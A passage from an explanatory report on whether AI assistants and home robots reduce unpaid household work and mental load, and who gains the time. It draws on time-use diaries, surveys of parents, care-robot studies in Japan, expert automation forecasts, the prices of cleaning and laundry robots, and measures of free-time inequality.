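Suh and Oh found the opposite among the Korean workers, whose use of AI cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time people saved had almost no relationship to how much more they produced, with a correlation of 0.008. Some of the saved time went to breaks at work, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of time on the job. These figures are based on workers' own estimates from memory, which can be inaccurate.

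The two results can both be true, because the American diaries measure how long people spent working, while the Korean survey separates active work from breaks. Someone could stay at the office later and still have more break time during the day. Breaks at the office don't help a parent get home in time to cook, but a parent working from home can use breaks to do laundry.

For people in jobs exposed to AI, these effects could easily outweigh the time chatbots save them at home. Even a tenth of the American increase in paid hours would be about 22 minutes a week, which is most of the half hour that AI might save on household tasks under the Google study's assumption.

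## Interviews and field studies of planning, remembering and caring

Remembering that a child is due for a vaccination takes a few seconds, often in the middle of something else, so time diaries and browsing records rarely capture it. Researchers have mostly had to study this cognitive household labour, or mental load, by asking people about it. Chatbots and agents may save women the most effort on this kind of work.

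### Anticipating, identifying, deciding and monitoring

The usual definition of cognitive household labor comes from the sociologist Allison Daminger's *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor* (2019). She asked both partners in 35 married couples, all graduates with young children, to log every decision they made outside their jobs over 24 hours, then interviewed them about their logs. Four activities kept recurring: anticipating a need, identifying options for meeting it, deciding among them and monitoring the result.

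In Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share "Cognitive Labor" and Why it Matters*, Daminger gives the example of a mother called Chelsea, who noticed that her toddler was waking earlier each day and foresaw losing sleep (anticipating). She asked friends for advice and compared clocks that turn green when a child is allowed to get up (identifying). She bought one (deciding), then watched whether her son stayed in bed (monitoring).

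In 26 of the 32 different-sex couples, the woman did more of this work overall. Women mostly led the anticipating and monitoring. Couples more often split or shared the work of identifying options, and usually made decisions together. When couples chose a daycare centre, for instance, the mother nearly always started the search and drew up a shortlist, then invited her husband to visit the finalists. Daminger points out that a couple can put off a big decision until a convenient time, while anticipating can interrupt work or leisure at any moment.

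Long interviews are useful for finding out what this work consists of. Both parents could explain why they had chosen their daycare centre, but only further questions revealed who had made the shortlist. Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a pattern is, however. The 32 couples were not a random sample, since all were graduates and most were white or Asian. Even if they had been, the true share of couples in which the woman does more could be anywhere from about 65 to 91 percent.

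### Mothers and fathers give different answers

Larger surveys also find that mothers do more. Weeks and Ruppanner (2024), in *A typology of US parents' mental loads*, surveyed 3,000 American parents about who usually handled 21 planning and remembering tasks. Mothers said they were mostly responsible for 71 percent of the tasks, and fathers said they were mostly responsible for 45 percent. For 15 daily tasks, such as planning meals and keeping the family calendar, mothers reported 79 percent and fathers 37 percent. For the other six, which involved repairs and money, fathers reported 65 percent and mothers 53 percent. Parents who earned $100,000 or more did not differ significantly from others, so a high salary doesn't seem to relieve a parent of this work.

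The answers about remembering to schedule appointments, such as dental check-ups, show how far the two sexes disagree.

| Who usually remembers to schedule appointments? | Mothers' answers | Fathers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly me | 83% | 34% |
| Mostly my partner | 4% | 33% |
| We share it equally | 11% | 30% |
| Someone else, or not applicable | 3% | 3% |

These mothers and fathers were not each other's partners, and 460 of the 3,000 were single parents, but there were too few single parents to explain such a large mismatch. Many parents must be overrating their own part or overlooking their partner's. When asked for their overall share of the household's mental work, fathers gave figures 16 percentage points higher than their answers about the 21 tasks implied, and mothers gave figures 7 points higher.

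*Cognitive household labor* (Aviv, Waizman and colleagues, 2024) measured planning a task separately from carrying it out. The study asked 322 mothers of three-year-olds about 30 household tasks, and they reported doing 73 percent of the planning and 64 percent of the physical work. These percentages come from a seven-point scale running from "all my partner" to "all me", so they are not shares of hours. Mothers with a larger share of the planning reported more stress, burnout and depression, while their share of the physical work was related only to the quality of their relationship. It isn't clear whether the planning causes the distress, since a mother under stress may also notice more of what she does. *Parenting stress spirals and a gendered labour division over the Christmas holidays* (2026) reports that mothers did more of the cognitive labour than fathers but were no more stressed.

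*Gendered Mental Labor* (Reich-Stiebert, Froehlich and Voltmer, 2023) reviews 31 studies, most of which found that women did the larger share of this work. The participants were mainly middle-class Americans and Europeans, so much less is known about poorer families and other countries.

Aviv and colleagues note that the difference between women and men in planning looks insignificant in time-use data, possibly because people plan while doing other things. An AI assistant that took over the remembering could therefore give a mother a less interrupted evening without increasing her free time.

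### Arranging a child's check-up

Suppose a four-year-old is due for a check-up. The table shows roughly how parents and a current AI agent could divide the work, if the agent had access to both parents' calendars and the clinic's booking system.

| Step | The job | What an agent can do | What a parent still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipate | Realize that a check-up is due | Track the recommended ages and send a reminder | Supply the child's records and notice new symptoms |
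| Identify | Find a time that suits everyone | Compare the clinic's free slots with both calendars | Explain which commitments can move |
| Decide | Choose a slot | Suggest one and book it | Approve it, or set rules in advance |
| Monitor | Make sure the visit happens and follow up | Fill in forms, rebook and track test results | Check for mistakes and judge whether the child is well |

A parent also has to take the child to the clinic, which probably takes longer than all the planning.

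An AI agent can anticipate only what someone has told it about. The Straits Times' *Can AI apps be a mum's second brain?* (2026) describes a five-year-old in Kansas who couldn't borrow a library book because he hadn't returned the last one. His family hadn't realized that the due dates followed a rotating schedule on a printed sheet from school. An agent could have reminded them only if someone had first photographed the sheet.

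An agent that mainly finds options takes over a step that many couples already share, so fathers would gain some of the time. Reminders relieve whoever does the anticipating, usually the mother. But if she also checks the agent's work, she does somewhat less anticipating but more monitoring. Reminders sent to both parents might prompt fathers to take on more, though no study here has tested this. Daminger suggests that clinics and schools could send timely reminders themselves, which would also help families who don't use an assistant.

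Daminger, in *Labor and love*, doubts that AI will greatly reduce the total amount of cognitive work. She compares it to a partner who is an excellent "Helper" but can't be the "Manager" who decides what is worth doing and to what standard. One reason is that explaining exceptions to an assistant is also work. She could tell it never to book meetings before 11 a.m., for example, but she makes exceptions for colleagues abroad. Her other reason is that she sees knowing what a child needs as a form of care that machines can't replicate.

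The practical objection should weaken as agents get better at learning people's habits. The objection about care would remain, but it applies much less to some tasks, such as comparing clinic opening hours, which few parents would miss.

### Who looks after the smart home

Household technology also creates work. Kennedy, Nansen and colleagues use the term "digital housekeeping" for the work of keeping a home's connected devices running (*Digital housekeepers and domestic expertise in the networked home*). This counts as unpaid work under Reid's test because a household could pay a technician to do it.

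Men seem to do most of the work of installing and managing smart home devices. *Resisting or Embracing the Smart Home?*, a Danish thesis based on home tours and interviews with 26 people in 15 households, found that mainly men did this work. UTS's *Who really benefits from smart tech at home?* (2025) cites a survey by the security company Kaspersky in which 72 percent of men and 47 percent of women set up their family's smart devices.

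When men take on the work of maintaining devices, the gap in unpaid work can narrow without saving women any time. If a man starts spending two hours a week on this and his wife's chores stay the same, the gap narrows only because he does more. UTS describes a husband, Hugo, who noticed that his wife looked stressed while cooking and tried to help by installing a smart clock to manage her timers, though she still did the cooking.

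Whether the two hours count as work is debatable. In a 2024 Norwegian study by Helene Fiane Teigen, women tended to see this upkeep as the man's hobby, and some thought men should do more of the traditional chores instead. The university OsloMet suggests that Norway's housework figures might look more balanced if they included digital housework. It would be reasonable to count repairing the heating controls, but less reasonable to count an evening spent choosing coloured lights.

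Other digital work falls more to women. *Can AI Free Women from the Mental Load of Caregiving?* (Cooper, 2026) cites research showing that women often take the lead in their family's online communication and oversee their children's use of media. An assistant that summarizes messages from school would therefore tend to save women's time, while one that fixes the wifi would tend to save men's.

The families in smart-home studies are often enthusiasts. For example, *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home*, by Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues, covers 31 early adopters in Australia and notes that women had shown particularly little interest in the technology. Enthusiasts probably spend more time adjusting their devices than a family that owns one robot vacuum, so these studies can't show how much digital housekeeping an ordinary home needs.

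### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best field evidence on care robots comes from paid care. For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, James Wright did ethnographic research (long observation and interviews) at places where people were developing and using care robots. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes his observation that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start them, explain them repeatedly to residents, watch them constantly during use and put them away afterwards. According to Hundt's (2024) summary of the book in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, the robots added to the staff's workload, disrupted the most meaningful parts of their jobs and were eventually returned.

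A larger study had more favourable results. The economists Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka used a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. Homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff than homes without, according to Stanford APARC's *Robot Adoption Brings Benefits to Japan's Aging Society*. The researchers also used regional differences in subsidies as a natural experiment to reduce selection bias, according to APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*.

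A home could need extra people to look after the robots, so having more staff doesn't mean that each person had less to do. In Experience Life's *Pumping Irony*, Lee says that robots reduced the rate at which workers quit, which is better evidence that they eased the work. Many care workers have painful knees and backs, and some of the robots help them lift residents.

Wright's fieldwork and the survey can both be right. The survey of employers covers hundreds of care homes, but its staffing figures don't show how each carer spent the day, so it would miss chores that watching staff at work can reveal. The fieldwork can't show whether robots added work in most homes. Newer robots may also need less attention than those of 2017.

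Robots would probably save less time in a family home than in a nursing home, because they would be used less often but need the same upkeep. Suppose a lifting robot saves 5 minutes per lift and needs 30 minutes a day of cleaning, charging and moving. A nursing home that uses it 40 times a day saves 170 minutes a day. A daughter who lifts her father four times a day saves 20 minutes but spends 30 on upkeep, so she loses 10. She might still want the robot to protect her back.

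Employees are paid for the time a robot takes up and go home at the end of a shift, while a family carer gives up her own time. A fall alarm could let a daughter sleep instead of checking on her father, but she would have to answer every false alarm herself. If a robot makes lifting less painful, she may care for him at home for longer, which could be what they both want but would not give her more free time.

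### Parents and carers who use AI now

*AI is changing motherhood for the worse* (McCloskey, 2026) reports that 81 percent of parents use AI for parenting support. The Straits Times reports that families use chatbots and specialized apps for planning, bills and child-care paperwork, and cites a survey in which two in three parents felt that AI had reduced their mental load. This result is encouraging but doesn't show how many hours parents saved. The article also warns of mistakes and risks to children's privacy.

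Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* (2025) describes AI companies marketing assistants to overwhelmed mothers. The assistants are free or cost much less than a human assistant, which could narrow the gap between families who can afford to hire help and those who can't. But marketing them to mothers may reinforce the idea that planning is a mother's job.

*The $330 billion opportunity* (2026) is a report by the consultancy PwC, sponsored by Meta. PwC interviewed carers to check whether its proposed uses of AI were realistic. Carers got the most from advice on decisions. Hands-off automation had limited value because they still had to monitor and double-check it. One carer complained that ChatGPT offered too many options for a trip to Italy. A parent who also cared for ageing parents said that finishing one task early just meant starting another.

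People in remote places or with little money wanted help with homework, budgeting and meals. One said that no tutor would drive out to them at six in the evening. A chatbot could give such a family help it never had, but a parent who sits down with the child to use it may have less free time as a result.

### Extra load or relief

Cooper, a sociologist at Stanford, argues that history gives little reason to expect "care AI" to free women. Technology enters homes where people already expect women to be responsible for the family, so it rarely changes who does the work. Constant connection has left women feeling that they are always on duty. Parenting standards are also rising as AI arrives, and mothers tend to set higher standards than fathers and judge themselves more harshly. An assistant that flags every school notice and researches every summer camp could give a mother with high standards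 more to do.

Cooper argues by analogy and cites no study that followed mothers before and after they began using AI. She writes that washing machines and vacuum cleaners increased women's load, but the diaries show that housewives' hours stayed about the same until 1965 and then fell. Her argument is more convincing for open-ended tasks than for paperwork, because a parent can always make a birthday party more elaborate but has little reason to keep working on an insurance claim after filing it.

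The strongest argument that AI relieves carers is that it can reduce their worry. One carer told PwC that the biggest benefit was partly "not having to think about it all the time". PwC gives the example of an assistant that reminds an older person to take medicine and alerts the family if they miss a dose. It might save only ten minutes a day but spare a daughter hours of worry.

PwC's headline figure is much less convincing. It estimates that AI could be worth up to 330 billion dollars a year to American households, using this calculation for each user:

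Value = (hours saved × average wage + costs avoided) × 0.27

PwC then multiplies by the number of users, assuming 40 percent adoption. It projects that rate for 2031, based on 11 percent today and growth of about 30 percent a year. At today's 11 percent, the same calculation would give about 91 billion dollars.

PwC's time savings of 18 to 42 percent are also assumptions, taken from the forecasting study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues rather than from measurements of people using AI. Applied to all the unpaid work in PwC's average day, they would save about 68 minutes a day, or eight hours a week, which is 16 times the half hour a week that the Google study assumed. Nearly half of the 330 billion dollars comes from household chores, where PwC assumes a saving of about 30 percent. But the uses it lists for chores, such as planning, reminders and troubleshooting, still leave someone to do the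 cooking and cleaning.

The estimate is a poor guide to free time because it excludes time spent resting. The factor of 0.27 is the share of saved time that PwC expects people to put to productive use, and it comes from a study of how clinicians would use freed time. PwC lowers the factor to 0.175 for households without care duties because they are more likely to spend the time on leisure.

The estimate also doesn't show which carers would gain most. PwC puts the value at 6,285 dollars a year for two adults who care for both children and older relatives, and 3,143 dollars for someone who cares alone. The second figure is half the first in every category of work, from chores to shopping, as if a single parent had only half as much housework as a couple.

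## Forecasts of automated chores, and what home robots can do so far

PwC took its assumed time savings from an expert forecast. For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan how much of the time people spend on 17 household tasks AI could take over. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Companies have since begun selling robots that fold laundry and wipe kitchen counters, so part of the forecast can now be checked.

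### What the 65 experts expected

The study adapted a method from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. For the 2013 estimate, machine-learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations were automatable, and an algorithm extended those judgements to 632 others. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought the answers might depend on who was judging, so they recruited academics, people from corporate laboratories and start-ups, and people on the business side, such as investors. They also aimed for similar numbers of women and men.

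Each expert read a short description of a task and saw how much time women and men currently spent on it. They then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show what percentage of that time AI could take over in five years and in ten. The experts with the highest and lowest answers explained their reasoning in writing. Everyone then saw the results and the anonymous explanations and could change their answers, which 57 of the 65 did on at least one question.

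On average, the experts thought AI could take over 27 percent of the time spent on a task within five years and 39 percent within ten. The ten-year estimate was 44 percent for housework and 28 percent for care. It was highest for grocery shopping, at 59 percent, and lowest for physical child care, at 21 percent.

The 39 percent figure is an average that gives each task equal weight, however many hours people spend on it. The press release *40% of time spent on chores could be automated within 10 years* (Hertog, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented it as 40 percent of all the hours people spend on housework and care. That would be right only if the tasks that take the most time were about as automatable as the others.

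Among the experts, the most pessimistic expected AI to take over an average of 9 percent of the time within ten years, and the most optimistic expected 72 percent. Forecasts averaged 42 percent among the British experts and 36 percent among the Japanese. For five years ahead, the averages were 32 and 24 percent, respectively.

In the UK, male experts were significantly more optimistic about automation than female ones, while in Japan the men were less optimistic than the women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that this reflects who does the housework. Working-age men in Japan do 18 percent as much unpaid work as women, compared with 56 percent in the UK. Some of the Japanese men said their estimates were low because few households would pay the high cost of automation, but one Japanese woman pointed out that people already buy expensive vacuum cleaners and rice cookers. The housework explanation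 is plausible, but splitting 65 experts by country and sex leaves an average of only 16 in each group, and the groups may also have differed in age.

The experts' estimates also varied by profession. Those in corporate laboratories and start-ups, who build the technology, gave the lowest average, 35 percent, compared with 40 percent for academics and 42 percent for business people. These differences are small compared with the gap between 9 and 72 percent, so a panel from a single profession would have produced a similar and equally uncertain average.

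Many experts also considered more than what would be technically possible, which was all the instructions asked them to judge. Most of the written reasons for low scores on care concerned other things, such as whether parents would accept a machine looking after a child and how it would affect the child's development. The 28 percent for care is therefore partly a forecast of what families will want, so a robot that could dress a toddler safely would not necessarily prove it wrong.

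### From percentages to hours

In *The future of unpaid work*, Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023) estimated how automation would change the hours people spend on housework and care in Japan and the UK. They linked unpaid activities to automation estimates for paid occupations, according to Nihon University's *Data and Methods*. This lets them use the large literature on jobs, but Frey and Osborne's figure for an occupation is the probability that the whole job is automatable. A 60 percent chance that machines can do a cleaner's job doesn't mean that cleaning time would fall by 60 percent.

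Nihon University's *Automation Data*, a website from the same project, also allows for people who don't want the technology. It multiplies the experts' percentage for each task by the share of the public who would like to use an automated service. If experts thought AI could take over 44 percent of a chore and half the public wanted that, the result would be 22 percent. This is more realistic than assuming everyone would use the service, but it may count reluctance twice, because many experts had already allowed for it. It could also understate the time saved if the people who want the service have the most housework.

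Even if the percentages were exactly right, they would not show who gains time. Suppose a woman does 16 hours of housework and 12 hours of care a week, and her husband does 10 hours of housework and 4 hours of care. Suppose also that AI takes over 44 percent of the housework and 28 percent of the care.

| Hours of unpaid work a week | Her | Him | Gap | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 28.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 66.7% |
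| After | 17.6 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 67.5% |
| After, if half her saving goes into higher standards | 22.8 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 72.9% |

The woman in the couple saves 10.4 hours and the man saves 5.5, so the gap between them shrinks by almost five hours. Her share of the work still rises slightly, because she saves 37 percent of her hours while he saves 39 percent of his. Care makes up a larger part of her work than of his, and AI takes over less of it than of the other work. Whether the couple has become more equal therefore depends on whether equality is measured by the gap in hours or by each partner's share.

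In the last row, she uses half of her saved time to do the work to a higher standard, and he uses none of his. She then gains 5.2 hours, less than he does, and the gap is slightly wider than before. He gains more than she does once she puts more than about 47 percent of her saved time into higher standards.

Her share rises because this couple does so much care. In the American diaries for 2025, care accounts for about a fifth of both women's and men's unpaid work. The same percentages would cut women's unpaid work by about 11 hours a week and men's by about 8, and women's share would stay at about 59 percent. Parents of young children are the most likely to see the gap in hours narrow while the mother's share rises.

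### Cleaning robots with people at the controls

If the five-year forecasts were right, AI should by now be able to take over about a quarter of the time that went into a typical chore in 2020. The forecasts concern what AI could do, so slow sales don't prove them wrong. Robot vacuums clean floors by themselves, but they were already the world's best-selling robots when the experts made their forecasts. For most other physical chores, the machines on sale in late 2026 do only part of the job, and people often have to help them.

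The clearest case is the start-up Tau Robotics, which began sending humanoid robots to clean selected homes in San Francisco for $30 an hour in July 2026, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) gives the price as 26 euros and mentions a waiting list. The pilot is open to 1,000 households, as CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports, and the robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026) reports that by December the company had added Los Angeles and was offering visits of one to three hours, usually with two robots.

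A person at a central location operates each robot with help from AI, and decides when to steer it and when to let it work alone. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News that current AI can't fully control a humanoid by itself. He said vacuuming was "working pretty well already" and basic wiping of counters was "pretty doable". Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, said he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house. He said robots still struggle to pick up objects from the floor. If so, someone in the household may have to tidy before a robot arrives. The company sped up at least one of its videos, so they are weak evidence of how fast the robots work.

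The household saves time much as it would with a human cleaner, since someone else still works while the robots clean. The price probably doesn't cover the cost. Each robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News. If two robots cleaned for 2,000 hours a year and lasted three years, the machines alone would cost about $17 an hour. If the $30 covers both robots, that leaves $13 to pay two operators, a driver and any repairs. The price could rise when the pilot ends, unless one operator learns to run several robots.

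Koch said many of the first customers had no cleaner or rarely used one. If so, the service would save families' own time rather than take work from cleaners. But he said this the day after the company announced the service, so it is weak evidence about who will use it.

### Laundry without the washing machine

Laundry robots can still leave people with much of the chore. Weave Robotics, another Californian start-up, began shipping a folding machine called Isaac 0 in early 2026. It costs roughly $8,000 and takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold common garments, and remote staff step in when it gets stuck, according to *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026). Geekspin's *This $8,000 laundry folding robot still needs a human helper* (2026) reports that it can't fold bed sheets, large blankets or clothes that are inside out.

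Its successor, Isaac 1, moves on wheels and has claws instead of fingers. It picks up dirty clothes, folds and puts away clean ones, makes the bed and tidies away shoes and toys, according to The Next Web's *Weave’s $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don’t need legs or fingers*. It works mostly on its own, though an operator can take over for difficult tasks. But it doesn't load or run the washing machine, so someone still has to be home to do the wash after the robot picks up the clothes and before it folds them.

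How much time a home robot saves depends more on how often it needs help from the household than on how fast it works. Someone who would otherwise spend 20 minutes folding a basket of clothes saves those 20 minutes even if the robot takes 90, as long as nobody has to watch it. If the person has to step in twice for five minutes each time, because the robot drops a sock or gets stuck, half of that saving is lost.

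The best-known general-purpose home robot is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X that folds laundry, unloads the dishwasher and waters plants. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO moves slowly, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs help with chores. In July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's new hands can sense touch and control their grip, but judged that the robot still could not do everyday chores reliably on its own.

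Company schedules have been a poor guide to when such robots arrive. In its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Weave promised a mobile robot for the autumn of 2025, about a year before Isaac 1 was due to reach its first customers. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla now hopes to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, and that the company blames the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI.

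One of the 65 experts wrote that machines could do most manual tasks if people designed the right surroundings for them, and that the real obstacle was cost. The Japanese company MW is trying this approach in a prototype home with sensors in every room and robots that travel on ceiling rails. A bag of groceries left in a container near the door moves to the kitchen by itself. Some movements are still slow or imperfect, according to News On Japan's *Physical AI Robot Aims to Fully Automate Household Chores*. Rebuilding a home around robots may make chores easier to automate, but tenants, who tend to be poorer than owners, usually can't install ceiling rails.

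Very few households have any of these machines. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), only a few thousand were doing any work, and most of the rest were for entertainment. Even if all 20,000 had gone to American homes, only about one household in 6,500 would have had one. The figure leaves out wheeled robots such as Isaac 1, but too few homes have robots for national time diaries to detect an effect yet.

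The five-year forecast looks too optimistic for laundry and kitchen work, unless a robot with a remote operator counts as automation. The experts may have been more accurate about shopping and paperwork, where software can do more than it could in 2021. The ten-year forecasts can't be checked until late 2030 and 2031, and robots could improve a lot before then.

### What an hour saved would cost

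Women spend more time than men on most of the chores these robots attempt. If a robot took over a quarter of the laundry and indoor cleaning in the American diaries, women would save about 75 minutes a week and men 28. That could narrow the gap in unpaid work more than software that did all the household management. A household would save this time only if it found the robot worth its price.

1X's *NEO Home Robot* lists NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. Isaac 1 costs $7,999, or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. The table applies the break-even rule to these prices, assuming that a robot lasts three years (the length of NEO's warranty), is then worth nothing, and costs nothing to power or repair.

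| | Cost per year | Hours saved a week to break even, at $15 an hour | At $30 | At $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, bought | $6,667 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| NEO, rented | $5,988 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Isaac 1, bought | $2,666 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Isaac 1, rented | $5,388 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The average American woman and man together spend about 6.9 hours a week on laundry and indoor cleaning. For a couple who value their time at $15 an hour, renting a NEO makes sense only if it saves more than 6.9 hours a week, so it would also have to do a good deal of kitchen work. At $30 an hour, it would have to save more than half of the 6.9 hours. Buying an Isaac 1 makes sense at $30 an hour if it saves about a quarter of them, or 1.7 hours, all from folding, tidying and making beds, since it doesn't run the washing machine.

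If people value free time at 40 percent of their earnings, Becker's rough figure for commuters, the three columns apply to people who earn $37.50, $75 and $150 an hour. At current prices and abilities, few households could justify buying a NEO just to save time. The first buyers will probably be rich or keen on new technology.

For the hourly cleaning service, the rule depends on how fast the robots work:

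Cost of an hour saved = $30 ÷ hours of a person's cleaning that the robots do in an hour

Each hour saved costs $30 if the two robots together clean as fast as one person, and $60 if they are half as fast. To be worth the cost to someone who values an hour at $15, they would have to clean at least twice as fast as one person.

Fortune (2025) reports that housekeepers charge about $170 to $220 a visit, and calculates that weekly visits at the higher price would cost as much as a NEO in under two years. That comparison favours the robot too much, because NEO can't yet do everything a housekeeper does. A three-hour visit from Tau's robots costs $90, so it would be better value than a housekeeper's visit only if the robots did at least about half as much cleaning.

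### Buying, renting and sharing

Renting suits people who doubt that a robot will work or who expect a better one next year, but it can cost more than buying. The total rent on an Isaac 1 exceeds its purchase price after 18 months, and over three years a renter would pay about twice as much as a buyer. A family without $7,999 in savings would therefore need the robot to save about twice as many hours to be worth having. Renting a NEO costs more than buying one only after 40 months, but the minimum term is six months, or about $3,000. 1X also plans to supply buyers before renters, so families who can afford to buy would start saving time sooner.

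Who earns the money may also affect what a couple buys. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite a finding that Japanese households were more likely to have a dishwasher when the woman's income was higher, but not when the man's was. There was no such contrast for air conditioners, computers or mobile phones. Women with higher pay may have more say in what the couple buys, or less time for washing up. Either way, among couples with the same total income, robots might spread faster where the woman earns more.

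Sharing a robot can make it affordable for more people, and the idea resembles the neighbourhood steam laundries of the 1920s. A folding machine like Isaac 0 could stand in the laundry room of a block of flats. If it ran for 12 hours a day and took 90 minutes to fold a load, it could fold 56 loads a week, enough for 18 households with three loads each. Over three years, each household would pay about $150 a year for the machine. If a household valued its time at $15 an hour, it would need to save about 12 minutes a week to justify that price. Residents would still have to carry their clothes downstairs, and someone would have to pay for the remote staff. Sharing works less well for tidying and bed-making, which people want done in their own homes at particular times.

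Tau's service is another form of sharing, in which the company keeps the robots and moves them between homes. A customer can book two hours every four weeks for $780 a year and doesn't have to store or repair the robot. The service may reach households that can't afford a humanoid, though only in cities with enough customers close together.

With public provision, who gains time would no longer depend on who can pay. A city might offer robot cleaning to disabled people, carers or single parents who badly need the time but whose wages are too low for a robot to pass the break-even test. Suppose it had $1 million to spend over three years. It could buy a NEO for each of 50 households or, at Tau's current price, pay for two hours of cleaning every fortnight for about 210. If Tau's two robots together clean as fast as one person, each of the 210 households would save an hour a week. Buying NEOs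 would then save more time in total only if each saved over 4.3 hours a week. Human cleaners might be the better choice for now, since they can pick things up from the floor. As with the water connections in Tangier, the city would probably also have to help people apply.

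## Which measures would show who gains time

Researchers who agree on how many hours a machine saved a couple can still disagree about who gained time, because they use different measures. Suppose a woman and a man each have 100 hours a week left after sleep and personal care. She does 30 hours of unpaid work and 25 of paid work, while he does 15 and 42. Then they get a robot and an AI assistant, which cut her unpaid work to 22 hours and his to 11. She takes extra shifts, so her paid work rises to 33 hours, while his stays at 42.

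| Hours a week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid work, her and him | 30 and 15 | 22 and 11 |
| Gap in unpaid work | 15 | 11 |
| Her share of unpaid work | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Total work, her and him | 55 and 57 | 55 and 53 |
| Free time, her and him | 45 and 43 | 45 and 47 |

The couple looks more equal when measured by the gap in unpaid work, which narrowed by four hours. Her share of that work didn't change, because both partners cut their hours by the same percentage. The couple's four extra hours of free time all went to him, so she now has two hours less than he does instead of two hours more. She does earn more than before, which may be what she wanted.

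### Unpaid work, total work and free time

The main official measure is indicator 5.4.1 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The UN Statistics Division's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) gives the formula, which countries apply to women and men separately:

Indicator 5.4.1 = (daily hours of housework + daily hours of care) ÷ 24 × 100

By this formula, American women spent about 16 percent of their time on unpaid work in 2025 and men about 11 percent. The average includes people who did none on the diary day, so it can fall because fewer people cook or because those who cook finish sooner. The indicator measures time spent on unpaid work, but not what people did with any time they saved.

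Total work adds paid hours to unpaid hours. By this measure, women in the average OECD country worked 25 minutes a day more than men (OECD, 2020). In the couple above, total work would show that the advantage had passed from her to him. But total work leaves out differences in sleep, study and personal care, which account for much of the leisure gap between American women and men.

The free-time gap is the most direct measure of who gains time. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *The Free-Time Gender Gap* (2024) calculated it from American time-use diaries for 2022, counting time spent on socializing, relaxing and hobbies. Women had 13 percent less free time than men, and mothers had 17 percent less than fathers. Among people aged 35 to 44, women had 23 percent less than men.

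Averages like these don't show how far the two groups overlap. For ten countries, UN Women reports the probability that a man spends more time on an activity than a woman does.

Free-time figures also need to be reported with income, since some people have free time only because they lack work. *Inequality in the Joint Distribution of Consumption and Time Use*, which covers Americans from 1975 to 2016, reports that leisure is highest among the families that consume least.

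### A Gini coefficient of free time

Economists usually summarize income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which *Flexible Bayesian Models for Time-Varying Income Distributions* (2026) defines from a curve showing how much of the total goes to each part of the population. An equivalent formula works for free time:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the free time of any two people, n is the number of people and x̄ is their average free time. G is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has it all.

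For the couple above, G falls slightly, from 0.0114 to 0.0109, because their average rises while the gap between them stays at two hours. The woman had two more hours than the man before and has two fewer after, but the Gini coefficient doesn't show this because it ignores who has which hours. Researchers would also have to report separate averages for women and men.

One-day diaries cause a bigger problem. Suppose everyone has two hours of free time on each of five working days and nine hours on each of two days off. Everyone then has 28 hours a week, so the true coefficient is 0. A survey that recorded one random day per person would give 0.36, because it would compare some people's Saturdays with other people's Tuesdays.

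Changes over time can still be informative if the pattern of working days and days off stays stable. *The Distribution of Leisure Time Across Countries and Over Time* reports that leisure became more unequal over about thirty years in all five industrialized countries studied.

### Who has too little time to run a household

Researchers can set a time-poverty line, a minimum amount of available time, and count the people below it. The economist Vickery proposed one in 1977, after noticing that official poverty lines assume a household has time for unpaid work. A family may be able to live on a poverty-level income only if someone cooks nearly every meal from cheap ingredients. Vickery suggested calculating how many hours a household lacks for this work, valuing them at the price of paid help and adding the cost to the household's poverty line.

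Vickery pooled the spare time of all the adults in a household, so a husband's idle evenings could cancel out his wife's shortage. Zacharias (2011), in *The Measurement of Time and Income Poverty*, proposed giving each adult a separate balance instead. This became the Levy Institute Measure of Time and Income Poverty. In simplified notation:

X = 168 − C − sR − L

C is the time everyone needs for personal care, R is the unpaid work the household needs, s is this person's share of that work, and L is paid work, including commuting. A negative X is a time deficit.

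Zacharias, Rios-Avila and colleagues (2026), in *How Poor Are Employed People in the United States?*, give the example of a couple with one child. Each parent needs 68 hours for personal care and spends 50 at work. The household needs 62 hours of unpaid work, and the wife does 90 percent of it.

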